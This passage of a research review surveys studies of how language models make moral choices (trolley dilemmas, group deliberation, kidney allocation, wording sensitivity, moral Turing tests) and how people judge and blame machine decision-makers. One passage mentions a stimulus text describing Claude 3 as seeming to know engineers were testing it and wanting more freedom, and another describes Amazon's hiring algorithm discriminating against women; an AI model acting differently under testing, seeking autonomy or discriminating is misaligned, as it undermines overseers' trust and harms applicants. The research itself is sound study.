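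An agent that only counted lives would make the same choice if the question were reversed. In one of Myers and Everett's studies, people guessed that an erratic adviser was the machine, and these models resemble that adviser more than a consistent calculator.

An older study, *A moral Turing test*, also counts against the expectation that AI will decide like a calculator. In it, 30 people judged 60 scenarios, and two early models in the GPT-3.5 family, davinci-002 and davinci-003, judged each scenario 30 times. The models were no more willing than people to approve of a sacrifice, and davinci-003 was less willing in personal dilemmas such as the footbridge case.

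Both people and models approved of impersonal sacrifices more often than personal ones, but the gap was wider for the models. It was 0.7 standard deviations for people, 2.2 for davinci-002 and 12.1 for davinci-003. The last figure is so large partly because the calculation divides by the variation in answers, and one model answering 30 times varies much less than 30 people do. The team's preprint, *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024), likewise reported that the models were more sensitive than people to personal framing.

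This is nearly the opposite of what people would expect from a machine without the emotions that hold humans back in the footbridge dilemma. The models could distinguish this sharply between personal and impersonal sacrifices without feeling anything, because developers train them on human writing and then reward answers that people find acceptable.

### Models that deliberate together

Developers increasingly have several models work on a task together, and a group may decide differently than its members would alone. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested this with six models: GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. Each model first worked alone, rating how acceptable various harmful acts were on a scale from 1 to 7. Then two or three copies of the same model discussed each dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to work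 toward a shared judgment. Afterwards, each copy gave a final rating in private.

The groups rated personal sacrifices as more acceptable than the same models did alone. On average, discussion multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by about 1.8. For example, if a model working alone rated a sacrifice 5 or higher in 20% of its answers, this would raise the figure to about 31%. Discussion made no significant difference in impersonal dilemmas.

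The size of the effect varied between models. In separate analyses, the odds rose about fivefold for Gemma 3, more than threefold for Qwen3, and roughly twofold for Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5 and QwQ. The odds for GPT-4.1 rose by a factor of about 1.8, but the change was reliable only for groups of three.

Human groups also become more utilitarian when they deliberate, though apparently for a different reason. One set of dilemmas in the study separates three influences on a decision: sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms, and a preference for not acting. In earlier research with the same method, human groups became more sensitive to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues found that some model groups instead became less sensitive to norms, while others became more impartial and endorsed helping strangers over people close to them.

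So a group can become "more utilitarian" in at least two ways. It can become more willing to accept instrumental harm, by giving less weight to the rule against killing, or it can move toward impartial beneficence, by no longer favouring friends and family. Someone worried about a hospital that consults several AI agents would probably find the first change much more alarming.

These results are the best support for the folk expectation in recent work on models, but the support is only partial. Keshmirian and colleagues compared each group with the same model working alone, not with a new sample of people. A model that starts out much more reluctant than people to make the sacrifice could therefore become much more willing in a group and still be more reluctant than people. The groups also consisted of identical copies, and a mixed group might argue differently.

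### Who gets the kidney?

Trolley problems are about how many people to save, but doctors more often have to decide *whom* to save. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) gave that kind of choice to nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3, and compared their choices with those of people who had answered the same questions in earlier research. The team, led from Penn State, presented the study at a conference on fairness and accountability in computing in June 2026.

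Each question described two patients who needed the same kidney. In the first experiment, the patients differed in age, in how much they drank, or in how many family members depended on them. The models made the same 14 choices as the human participants, 60 times each, with their earlier answers still in the chat.

Most models agreed with the human majority in preferring younger patients and lighter drinkers, but differed from it on dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer dependents, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was inconsistent. GPT-4o and the two DeepSeek models favoured the patient with more dependents when nothing else differed, but disagreed with the human majority when age or drinking differed too.

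A second experiment used eight types of patient, who varied in age (30 or 70), drinking (once a month or five times a day) and health (otherwise healthy or with skin cancer in remission). The 289 human participants generally gave age more weight than drinking, but sometimes passed over a young patient who drank heavily and had had cancer. Many models put drinking first. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker, while the DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. In *Who gets the kidney?*, Penn State's account of the study, Hosseini said that chatbots "fixate on a single factor", whereas people balance several (Fetzer, 2026).

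Not all models put heavy weight on drinking, however. Before the researchers gave them extra training, four open models chose the lighter drinker less often than people did.

### Decisive, but not necessarily utilitarian

The models' choices also varied much less than people's. In the first experiment, the less popular patient received 17% of the human choices, but only 0.2% to 6.2% of each model's. Although one person who answered the same question 60 times would presumably repeat herself too, Dickerson and colleagues argue that the spread of a single model's answers matters because a hospital using AI might consult the same model for every patient.

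The researchers then let people and models flip a coin instead of choosing. People used the coin in most scenarios, while the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models but still much less than people. Replacing the coin with options such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

Extra training made open models less decisive, but often in the wrong cases. After training on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, Qwen3-14B correctly predicted 77% of those people's further choices between two patients, up from 58%. When the training decisions included coin flips, the models began to flip coins too. But in more than 60% of those cases, the person they were predicting had made a definite choice.

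A machine can act without hesitating, and differ from people, without being utilitarian. Never hesitating fits the popular image of a calculator, but a machine that follows one strict rule has no need to hesitate either. Every choice in this study saves exactly one person, so counting lives cannot settle it. A utilitarian would have to compare the other consequences of giving the kidney to each patient, such as how long each would live and who else would be affected.

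By that standard, the models' choices are mixed. In another set of contested cases, the models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain and to how much the patient could work afterwards, which looks like a concern with outcomes. DeepSeek's preference for the younger patient might also maximise years of life. But Llama 3.3 would give the kidney to a 70-year-old who rarely drinks over a 30-year-old who drinks heavily, which is hard to justify by years gained. Choosing the patient with fewer dependents is even harder to justify on utilitarian grounds, because a death usually harms more people when more people depend on the patient.

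The models also tended to choose against patients with a record of serious crimes, whatever the other considerations. People who do this are usually thinking about what the patient deserves, not how much good the kidney would do. Dickerson and colleagues therefore describe the choices in terms of several ethical theories without assigning the models to any of them.

### Shame and shave

All these comparisons assume that a model's answer reflects the moral content of the question. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 30 short descriptions of good and bad acts from earlier research. It changed a few words in each, sometimes a single letter, so that the description looked much the same but meant something else. Each of 374 Americans rated either the original or the reworded acts from −4 (extremely unethical)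 to 4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and Centaur, a version of Llama trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments.

The models got the same instructions as the people, including a warning that strange words were not mistakes. They also got some examples of rated acts. These are the average ratings for four of the acts.

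| Act (changed words in brackets) | People, original | People, reworded | GPT-4o-mini, original | GPT-4o-mini, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame (shave) him | −2.9 | 0.5 | −3.9 | −3.8 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully (rightfully) convicted prisoners | 2.6 | −1.4 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour (mosquito) | −2.4 | 1.2 | −3.5 | −3.3 |
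| Setting traps to kill stray cats (rats) | −2.8 | 1.2 | −4.0 | −1.6 |

On the original acts, every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher. On the reworded acts, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. People's ratings moved by an average of 2.2 points when the wording changed, compared with 0.4 for GPT-4o-mini and about 1.2 for Llama and Centaur. Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models were responding more to similar text than to similar meaning.

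The first set of correlations is also less impressive than it looks. People rated nearly all of the original acts as either clearly good or clearly bad, so a model that only separated good acts from bad ones would have scored almost as high. Many of the reworded acts are morally neutral or just peculiar, and people disagreed about them more, so part of the drop may reflect harder questions. That can't explain why GPT-4o-mini gave almost the same rating to shaming an old man and shaving him, although a newer model might well rate them differently.

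The result also raises a doubt about trolley problems, although none of the 30 acts was one. Philosophers, psychologists and journalists have written about the footbridge case so often that a model's training data almost certainly includes it. A model that refuses to push the man may be repeating the usual verdict on a famous story, and it might give a different kind of answer to an unfamiliar dilemma in a hospital.

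Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models were highly sensitive even to changes that carry no meaning, such as labelling the options "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They argue that earlier conclusions about models' moral judgments cannot stand, because the way researchers presented the options biased the answers.

Researchers also sometimes have to prompt a model again to get a choice. Barabadi and colleagues gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the exact questions that people had answered in earlier studies. Occasionally a model replied that, as an AI, it had no feelings or moral preferences, so the researchers asked it to pick one of the options. This follow-up makes it possible to compare the model's answers with people's, but someone who asked the chatbot for advice might have received only the first reply.

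### Which AI, and which question?

A claim about "the values of AI" means little unless it specifies the model and the question. Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek chose different recipients for the same kidney. After talking to copies of themselves, Gemma 3 changed its ratings much more than GPT-4.1 did. What developers say they want their models to value is a separate question.

Models also differ outside life-and-death dilemmas. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) used a questionnaire based on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into types such as care, fairness, loyalty and respect for authority. Models from most major developers relied on different foundations from one another and from a representative sample of people. These differences grew as models became more capable, so newer models won't necessarily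 converge on human values.

The training that turns a model into an assistant may be partly responsible. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a large study in which this training made models worse at imitating people, and more so with each generation. The study tested how well models imitate people on request, not what they answer when speaking for themselves, so it is only indirect evidence about their moral choices.

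Models also agree with people more when people agree with each other. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) compared models with people on 1,618 real-life dilemmas and found that the models reproduced human judgments only where most people shared the same view. In the kidney study, too, models agreed closely with people when one patient was better placed in every respect but often disagreed with them when the choice was contested. A test made up of easy cases could therefore suggest that a model shares human values even if it would disagree with most people on the cases where they need advice.

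### Moral Turing tests

People who read a chatbot's answer usually see its reasons as well as its choice. A machine passes a moral Turing test if people can't tell its moral reasoning from a human's. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) reports an early version of this test with GPT-4 and a final sample of 286 US adults.

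Participants read ten pairs of short passages about why an act, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, was or wasn't wrong. GPT-4 had written one passage in each pair, and a student in an introductory philosophy course had written the other. Before learning that a computer was involved, participants rated GPT-4's passages higher on almost every measure, including how virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy the writer seemed.

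The researchers then told participants that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked them which one. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, about 80% of participants identified GPT-4's passage more than half the time. If everyone had guessed at random, only about 38% would have got at least six of the ten pairs right. GPT-4 therefore failed the test, and Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognized its passages because they seemed better than the students'.

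A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes that apparent superiority to style. This is plausible because polished writing can make an ordinary thought sound wise. The test also provides little evidence about whether people recognise a calculating machine, because the passages concerned wrongdoing such as robbery and breaches of social convention, and nobody had to weigh one life against five.

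The later test, which Google DeepMind and two European universities published in August 2026, did include such dilemmas. In *A moral Turing test*, 230 people, most of them in the United Kingdom, each read about 45 answers to the 60 scenarios. They knew that some answers came from AI, and they earned a small bonus for each source they identified correctly. They also said whether they agreed with each decision and with the reasons for it.

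Participants identified the source correctly 64% of the time when the machine was davinci-002 and 71% when it was the more advanced davinci-003. They relied on the models' longer answers, fewer typing errors and less frequent use of "I". For a third group, the researchers had a model shorten davinci-002's answers and add some typing errors. This group's accuracy was below 60%, but still above the 50% that guessing would produce.

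### Agreeing with the machine by mistake

Overall, participants did not prefer the answers that humans had actually written. They agreed more with humans about everyday matters, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer, but more with the AI about personal moral dilemmas. The greater agreement with the AI was reliable only for davinci-003. It may have had little to do with reasoning quality, because half of the agreement score came from the yes-or-no decision. Davinci-003 rejected personal sacrifices more often than the human writers did, and most people reject them too.

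The pattern changed when the researchers sorted the answers by who participants *thought* had written them. Participants agreed less with answers they believed were AI-written, whatever the true source, in all three kinds of scenario, though the difference was not significant for davinci-003's set of personal dilemmas taken alone. Both results can be true because participants often attributed AI answers they liked to humans.

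The researchers interpret this as a bias in favour of one's own group. That may be right, but participants guessed the sources themselves, so some could have disagreed with a callous answer first and then concluded that a machine wrote it. To measure the effect of the belief itself, researchers have to label answers at random. The experiment with GPT-4 and the newspaper ethicist did so, and naming the sources made people only modestly less likely to choose the AI's answer. Believing that an answer came from an AI therefore probably lowers agreement with it, but by less than a comparison based on people's own guesses might suggest.

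### Why did people reject cost-benefit language?

The researchers trained a statistical model to predict participants' responses from the words in each answer. Words such as "lives", "save" and "deaths" predicted disagreement with an answer, while "murder" predicted agreement. Among the shortened answers, "save", "sacrificing" and similar words also predicted that people would guess an AI had written the text. The researchers suggest that participants may have rejected cost-benefit reasoning because they expected AI to favour it.

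The data support one half of this suggestion much better than the other. Participants seem to have treated talk of saving lives as a sign that a machine had written the answer, even with money at stake. This is good evidence for the folk theory because it comes from people's behavior, not only from their survey answers. The cue was also partly valid, since those words were more common in the AI's answers in the shortened set.

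The evidence that the expectation caused the disagreement is weak. Nobody asked participants what they expected from AI. Words like "lives" and "deaths" appear mostly in personal dilemmas, where people reject the sacrifice no matter who recommends it. Individual words also don't show whether an answer supported the sacrifice, because "it would save five lives" and "no number of lives could justify this" both contain "lives". Participants may just have disliked the idea of killing someone to save others.

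The British studies of moral advisers also cast doubt on the idea that people punish cost-benefit reasoning because they associate it with AI. If that were the reason, a utilitarian recommendation should reduce trust in an AI adviser more than trust in a human one, but Myers and Everett found no sign of this. A direct test would first ask participants what kind of argument they expect from humans and from AI, then randomly label the same cost-benefit argument "human" or "AI".

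### How accurate is the expectation?

People seem to be roughly right about how the older models talked. Davinci-002 mentioned saving and sacrificing more than human writers did, at least in the shortened answers, and observers could use those words to identify its answers. But the model was no more likely than humans to approve of a sacrifice, so someone who inferred its choices from its vocabulary would have been wrong.

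In the footbridge dilemma, the expectation that machines will be utilitarian was wrong for davinci-003, and the other studies of models working alone give it little support. It fits groups of models better, since they moved toward the sacrifice in every case that Keshmirian and colleagues tested. But the size of the shift depended on the model, and nobody has shown that the groups ended up more utilitarian than people. For choices like the kidney case, where no option saves more lives, "utilitarian" is too vague to test until someone specifies which consequences the machine is supposed to count.

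## Who should decide and who is blamed

A patient's family might agree that an operation was worth the risk and still think that a computer should not have ordered it. Their objection is about who should decide, so a computer that made better decisions might not satisfy them.

Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, examined this objection in nine online studies, in which most participants read short stories about driving, law, medicine or war. In the simplest study, 242 people from the United States and Canada read that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions, and that either a human driver or a computer program would make them in a new car. They rated on a five-point scale whether this was appropriate, whether the driver or program should be the one to decide, and whether it should be forbidden to. The researchers reversed the last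 rating and averaged the three into a permissibility score, which was 4.3 for the human and 2.8 for the program.

### Parole, surgery and missile strikes

In the parole study, participants judged either a committee of experts and community representatives or a government supercomputer called CompNet. In the medical story, a child named Jason will probably be paralysed after a car accident. An operation could repair his spine but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents in time. Either Dr. Jones or a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate. In the military story, either Colonel Jones or CompNet fires a missile at a suspected terrorist in a crowded suburb.

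Participants also rated how well the human or machine could think and feel, and Bigman and Gray used these ratings in mediation analyses. In the parole study, the committee's permissibility score was 1.6 points higher than CompNet's. About 0.8 of those points were consistent with a path through perceived agency and about 0.2 with a path through perceived experience. The other 0.6 reflected something else. The table gives the same estimates for all the studies that included this analysis. (The two paths can add up to more than the gap, because whatever else distinguishes the human from the machine can favour the machine.)

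| Decision | Human's score | Machine's score | Points through agency | Points through experience | Story says the machine lacks compassion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parole | 3.4 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | No |
| Surgery, child dies | 2.8 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Strike, four children die | 3.0 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Same strike, shorter description | 2.8 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | No |
| Strike, good or bad outcome | 3.5 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Yes |
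| Surgery, child recovers | 3.4 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 (not reliable) | No |

Bigman and Gray conclude that people object partly because machines seem unable to think or feel fully. The evidence is weaker for feeling than for thinking. Feeling accounted for more of the objection than thinking in all three studies whose story described the machine as "totally lacking in emotional compassion", but in only one of the three that left this out. When the story doesn't mention a lack of compassion, the machine's supposed inability to think things through may matter at least as much.

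In the study with both good and bad outcomes, CompNet's average rating for feeling was 1.1 on a scale that starts at 1, and the ratings hardly varied, so they can't show whether people who see more feeling in a machine also give it more permission. The estimated link between feeling and permission therefore comes almost entirely from the people who judged Colonel Jones.

In one experiment, Bigman and Gray varied the description of the colonel's mind. Among 485 participants, those who read that he had a strong capacity to feel gave him a score of 3.2, compared with 2.8 from those who read that he had little. Describing his capacity to think as strong or weak made a similar difference (3.3 against 2.7). So people are less willing to let someone decide when he is described as unfeeling. But even the unfeeling colonel scored far above CompNet's 1.9 in the earlier study of the same kind of strike,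 which suggests that people also have some other objection to the computer. They may want the decision made by someone a court can punish, or simply by a human.

### When the outcome is good

People might reject machines because they assume that machines will make worse decisions. Bigman and Gray tested this by telling participants how each decision turned out. When the missile killed the terrorist and caused only minor injuries to bystanders, people approved more of both the human and the machine, but the gap between them did not reliably shrink. In the medical case, when Jason regained control of his body, the computer system HealthComp still scored 0.7 points below Dr. Jones.

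This shows that a single success isn't enough to remove the objection, though it doesn't quite show that people ignore results. Readers were asked who should make "these decisions", so they may have been thinking about the next patient as well as Jason, and one good operation is weak evidence of how HealthComp would treat her. A track record is a better test, and Bigman and Gray included one among three attempts to make the machine more acceptable.

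### Advice, emotion and expertise

The most popular choice was to have the machine advise the doctor. Of 100 people who chose who should decide about Jason's operation, 64 wanted Dr. Jones to decide after hearing HealthComp's recommendation, 32 wanted Dr. Jones alone to decide, and 4 wanted HealthComp to decide. People could not choose to have a second doctor advise Dr. Jones, so some of the 64 may just have thought that two opinions are better than one.

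People were not clearly more willing to let the machine decide when it seemed to have emotions. A further 240 people listened to a recording of HealthComp, which either spoke in a flat computer voice and said it had no emotions, or spoke expressively and said it did. The average permissibility score was 2.3 for the flat version and 2.4 for the emotional one, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = .32).

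This was a weak test, though, because few listeners believed the recording. The expressive voice raised HealthComp's rating for feeling only from 1.1 to 2.0 out of 5. The mediation analysis is consistent with two opposite effects. Listeners may have become more willing to let the machine decide because it seemed to have more of a mind, but less willing for another reason. Bigman and Gray suspect the other reason is that a computer with emotions is unnerving.

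The effect of a better record depended heavily on how people learned about it. When 201 participants had to choose between a doctor, Dr. Jones, and a machine, HealthComp, only 7% chose the machine if both had a success rate of 75%. If HealthComp's rate was 95% and the doctor's stayed at 75%, 72% chose the machine, and 28% chose the doctor even though his decisions turned out badly five times as often.

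In another version, each participant rated only one decider. Everyone learned that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. Some were told that their decider also had a 75% success rate, and others that its rate was 95%. The higher rate made no reliable difference to the ratings here. HealthComp scored 2.6 with a 95% success rate, while a doctor with a 75% rate scored 2.9, although the evidence for that difference was marginal. People will evidently accept a more accurate machine when they have to compare it directly with a person, but they may not make the comparison unprompted.

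These participants had nothing at stake and were all from North America. Bigman and Gray also point out that they did not test non-moral decisions, so the aversion may not be specific to morality. Someone who rejects CompNet for parole hearings might also object to letting it choose a school's new curriculum.

### A missile strike and a chain of command

In the story of CompNet and Colonel Jones, participants judged whether the decider should have been the one to decide. Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, in *AI in the Sky*, instead asked what the agent ought to do and how much blame it deserved. Their story follows the film *Eye in the Sky*. Terrorists are preparing a suicide bombing, and military and legal commanders have approved a missile strike against them, but the missile could kill a child. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI then either launches the missile or cancels the strike.

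Participants applied the same norm to the pilot, the AI and the drone. Before learning the decision, 83% thought the pilot should launch, 83% thought the AI should, and 80% thought the drone should. If people wanted machines to be more willing than humans to sacrifice one person for the greater good, the figures for the AI and the drone should have been higher than the pilot's.

People did blame the pilot and the machines differently. In the first study, which began with 720 people, the pilot received more blame than the machines for cancelling the strike and somewhat less for launching it. Judgments of wrongness showed the same pattern. For cancelling, 26% thought the pilot was wrong, compared with 20% for the machines. For launching, the figures were 15% for the pilot and 28% for the machines. The effect on blame was small, about a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation, but it appeared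 again in a second study with 549 people.

In the mine dilemma, people blamed a robot more than a man for doing nothing, but here they judged the human more harshly for it. A general wish for machines to act, or to save the most lives, can't explain both results.

Malle and colleagues think the chain of command explains why people judge the pilot and the machine differently. A pilot who launches the missile is doing what his superiors approved, which partly excuses him, and a pilot who cancels is defying them. People may not see a machine as bound to its commanders in the same way, so they may excuse it less for launching and blame it less for cancelling.

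A third study tested this with a pilot who had obtained full authority to decide for himself. On a 100-point scale, people had blamed the ordinary pilot over 20 points more for cancelling than for launching. For the pilot with full authority, the difference was 8.5 points. The researchers also removed the word "autonomous" from all but the first mention of the drone, and the difference between drone and pilot was no longer statistically significant. Both results fit the explanation but don't confirm it, because the evidence that authority changed the pattern of blame was marginal (p = .07), and the lack of a significant difference between drone and pilot doesn't show that people treated them the same.

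If the explanation is right, people can blame a machine differently because of its place among the people who give it orders, without thinking about its feelings. An army or a hospital could then change how people divide blame by making clear who had authorised what.

The participants who accepted the same norm for machines were also a selected group. Malle and colleagues excluded anyone whose explanations showed that they didn't regard the machine as a moral agent, which removed 29% of those who read about the AI in the first study and 51% of those who read about the drone. Many of those excluded would presumably have told Bigman and Gray that no machine should make such a decision. The findings are therefore compatible. Many people don't want a drone to decide, and those who can imagine it deciding want it to do what a pilot should do.

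### Weaker outrage at biased algorithms

The missile strike is a hard choice with a defensible case on each side. When a machine does something plainly wrong, people often react less strongly than they would to a human. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022) call this the algorithmic outrage deficit in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. They based their materials on a real program that Amazon developed to screen job applicants, which marked down résumés containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Amazon scrapped the program and said it had never used it.

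In eight studies, participants read about either an algorithm or a human that discriminated against women in hiring. The participants included Americans recruited online, a sample chosen to resemble the British population, and employees of Norwegian technology firms. People were less outraged by the algorithm, mainly because they were less likely to think that prejudice had motivated it. Among the Norwegians, this difference remained even for those who knew more about AI. But participants were more outraged by the algorithm when its programmers were men at a company known for sexist practices, which let participants attribute a prejudiced motive to the people behind it.

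This explanation is narrower than saying that machines lack feeling in general. People who think a manager is prejudiced think he dislikes women or believes them less capable, and a machine might seem to lack that motive even to people who thought it could feel pain or joy. *Algorithmic Discrimination Elicits Less Desire for Moral Punishment than Human Discrimination* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) reports a related result from six experiments, in which people had less desire to punish a discriminating algorithm than a discriminating human. The paper attributes this to the belief that algorithms lack free will, which has more to do with agency than with feeling.

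*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), a conference poster, conflicts with the studies in which algorithms seemed less prejudiced. Across its four studies, 1,252 participants thought that sexism motivated an algorithm more than it motivated a human who did the same thing. Bigman also led the work on the outrage deficit, so unfamiliarity with the earlier experiments can't explain the conflict. The conflict suggests that the motive people see in an algorithm depends on details of the scenario.

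### The moral deficiency effect

Chinese psychologists use the term "moral deficiency effect" for people's broader tendency to react less strongly to an AI's wrongdoing than to a human's. Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Moral Deficiency Effect of Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making*, first asked 176 people about three cases in which a company rejected job applicants without prestigious degrees, laid off mostly workers over 35, or promoted almost no women. Some participants were told that a human manager had made the decisions, and others that an algorithm had.

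| Average reaction (1–7) | Human manager | Algorithm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral cognition, such as judging responsibility | 5.2 | 4.7 | 0.5 |
| Moral emotion, such as anger | 5.3 | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| Moral behaviour, such as willingness to punish or protest | 5.2 | 4.0 | 1.2 |

The gap in people's judgments was less than half the size of the gaps in their feelings and their readiness to act. Many participants apparently recognised that the algorithm had done something wrong but weren't moved to do much about it.

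Hu and colleagues then varied what people read about the decision-maker's mind before telling them that it had discriminated against women. In one experiment, some participants read that the language model Claude 3 could reason, seemed to know that engineers were testing it, and wanted more freedom. Their average reaction to a discriminating AI was 5.3, compared with 4.8 among people who had read a neutral history of machines. In another experiment, a text about AI with near-human emotions raised the average from 4.1 to 4.9. Similar texts about insightful or sensitive humans did not reliably change reactions to a human manager.

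Describing a machine as having feelings strengthened reactions here but had no robust effect on judgments of the machine called Alice, perhaps because the descriptions covered different feelings. Alice's descriptions concerned fear, awareness and personality, while the Chinese text concerned empathy, the ability to recognise and respond to other people's emotions. Hu and colleagues argue that people will hold an agent fully responsible for causing pain only if it can grasp others' pain.

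But the experiments don't separate feeling from thinking very well. A machine that longs for freedom seems to have feelings as well as thoughts, so the text meant to raise perceived agency could also have made the machine seem more able to feel. One of the questions about feeling asked whether AI can *understand* emotions, which a machine might do without having any. When 376 people rated AI on both feeling and thinking, the two ratings had a correlation of 0.83. Each rating's link with moral reactions was only just statistically significant.

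A last experiment tested ways to remove the deficiency. Participants who read a plain history of AI had an average reaction of 3.6 to a discriminating algorithm. The average was 5.1 among those who read a text in which a driving assistant gave its name and described its mission, 4.9 among those who read a text praising AI as objective, fair and transparent, and 5.6 among those who read both. Even the praise made people less forgiving, perhaps because someone who has heard that AI is impartial has more reason to feel let down when it favours men.

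### Paying to punish a machine

News coverage in October 2026 seemed to contradict all this. *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* (Dolan, 2026) described a different set of experiments, with more than 6,000 participants, in which people became as angry at an unfair algorithm as at an unfair human and retaliated as often, even when it cost them money.

The original paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm, but Not of Experiencing Punishment* (Eng and Yam, 2026), is more cautious about what people gain from punishing machines. It found that people regard machines as capable of wrongdoing and punish them for it. In one study, however, people felt less satisfied that justice had been done after punishing a machine than after punishing a human, and later studies replicated only some of these findings. According to Dolan, participants had a stronger sense of justice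 when the machine responded by sounding hurt or promising to make fairer offers.

Other evidence on unfair offers is mixed. Researchers often use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. A rejection leaves both with nothing, so anyone who turns down a low offer gives up money to punish the proposer. Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues found in *Ultimatum Bargaining* that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike. But they were more willing to give up money when a human would benefit from the algorithm's earnings, which suggests that some of their anger was directed at the beneficiary. In *Fairness is based on quality not just quantity*, people rejected offers of inferior quality, such as less desirable coins, more often from a human than from a computer. Some rejected them from the computer too,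 perhaps because they disliked the inequality itself.

Two differences between the studies could explain why people seem lenient toward a biased algorithm but vengeful toward an unfair one. First, people who read about hiring are onlookers, while people who receive an unfair offer are its victims. Second, how people judge a manager who rejects women depends heavily on whether he is a bigot, but an offer of two dollars out of ten is unfair whatever the proposer's motive. No experiment seems to have varied both, so this is only a conjecture.

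Whether people retaliate against a machine can also depend on how much of a mind it seems to have. In an experiment by Yam (2022), a robot supervisor gave people negative feedback about their work. When the robot was more humanlike, people attributed more agency to it, found its treatment of them more abusive, and were more likely to retaliate by switching it off.

People may want to punish machines without believing that punishment would achieve anything. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues report two studies with 3,559 participants, who wanted to punish automated agents despite attributing no mental states to them. The participants doubted that punishment would deter wrongdoing or give the machine what it deserved. They were also unwilling to let machines own assets, which a machine would need to pay a fine. In *Till I can get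 my satisfaction*, Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) raise the possibility of a "satisfaction gap", in which the public remains dissatisfied whether the law punishes the AI or a human in its place.

### Asking for a human decider

These attitudes could affect which tasks people hand over to AI, how they check the results, and how they respond to harm. Most of the experiments above used short stories, so they don't directly show how a regulator or a hospital manager would act.

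People may insist on a human decider because they believe machines can't feel, which is a poor reason. Bigman and Gray tested part of this. They found that people preferred a human even when the machine's decision turned out well, and that this preference was associated with seeing less mind in the machine. There are good reasons to want a human in charge that have nothing to do with feeling. A doctor can explain herself to a family, lose her licence, or notice that the patient in front of her doesn't match the file.

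The reason people want a doctor involved determines what kind of oversight would satisfy them. Suppose a hospital has a kind doctor approve each of HealthComp's recommendations after glancing at it for five seconds. People who wanted compassion might be content, but people who wanted somebody to catch mistakes should not be. It is only an inference that the public would accept this arrangement, because the 64 people who chose a doctor who receives advice did not say how carefully he should check it or how often he should overrule it.

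Insisting on a human can also lead to more deaths. At the success rates in the story, 25 of every 100 decisions by the doctor would turn out badly, compared with 5 of every 100 by the machine. A society might still reasonably choose the doctor for the sake of accountability, but it should know that more decisions would turn out badly as a result.

### Looking for the wrong fault

People who expect AI to be cold may check it for coldness and miss its other faults. This is only an inference, but it has some basis. In the British studies of moral advisers, people thought the adviser that always recommended the sacrifice was the most likely to be a machine. The language models researchers have tested had different weaknesses, such as favouring inaction, changing their answers when someone relabelled the options, and fixating on one fact about a patient.

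An inspector can spot a ruthless recommendation by reading it alone, but she has to compare several to detect inconsistency. For example, she might read 200 recommendations about which patients should receive a kidney, checking each for callousness, and approve the system because the language is always considerate. If she didn't try listing the patients in a different order, she wouldn't learn that doing so would have changed a third of the recommendations.

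An experiment could test this by giving reviewers a set of decisions with planted faults, some callous and some inconsistent, and telling each reviewer at random that either a human or an AI had made them. If the folk theory misdirects attention, reviewers who believed they were checking an AI would find more of the callous decisions and fewer of the inconsistent ones than reviewers who believed they were checking a human.

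People do care about other faults when they have some control over a system. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool had participants accept or reject offers in an ultimatum game. Those whose answers trained an AI gave up money to teach it to be fair. This is closer to real supervision than reading a story, because the participants' choices shaped how the AI would behave. But they were teaching a value they already had in mind, whereas an inspector has to find faults she may not have thought of.

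### Reacting too weakly to harm

The outrage studies are most relevant to how people respond after an AI has caused harm. Researchers have tested the weaker outrage many times, at least in stories, but the idea that it leads to fewer boycotts, lawsuits or new laws is an inference.

A weaker reaction to discrimination by an algorithm can be justified. If people are angry at a manager because he despises women, it makes sense for them to be less angry at an algorithm, which doesn't despise anyone. But Bigman and colleagues found that people were also less likely to hold an organisation responsible, or to find it legally liable, when its algorithm discriminated than when its employee did. This is a problem because the rejected applicants lose the same jobs either way, and the company chose to use the algorithm. A company could escape some blame by automating a decision, though it would also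 receive less credit if the algorithm made its hiring fairer.

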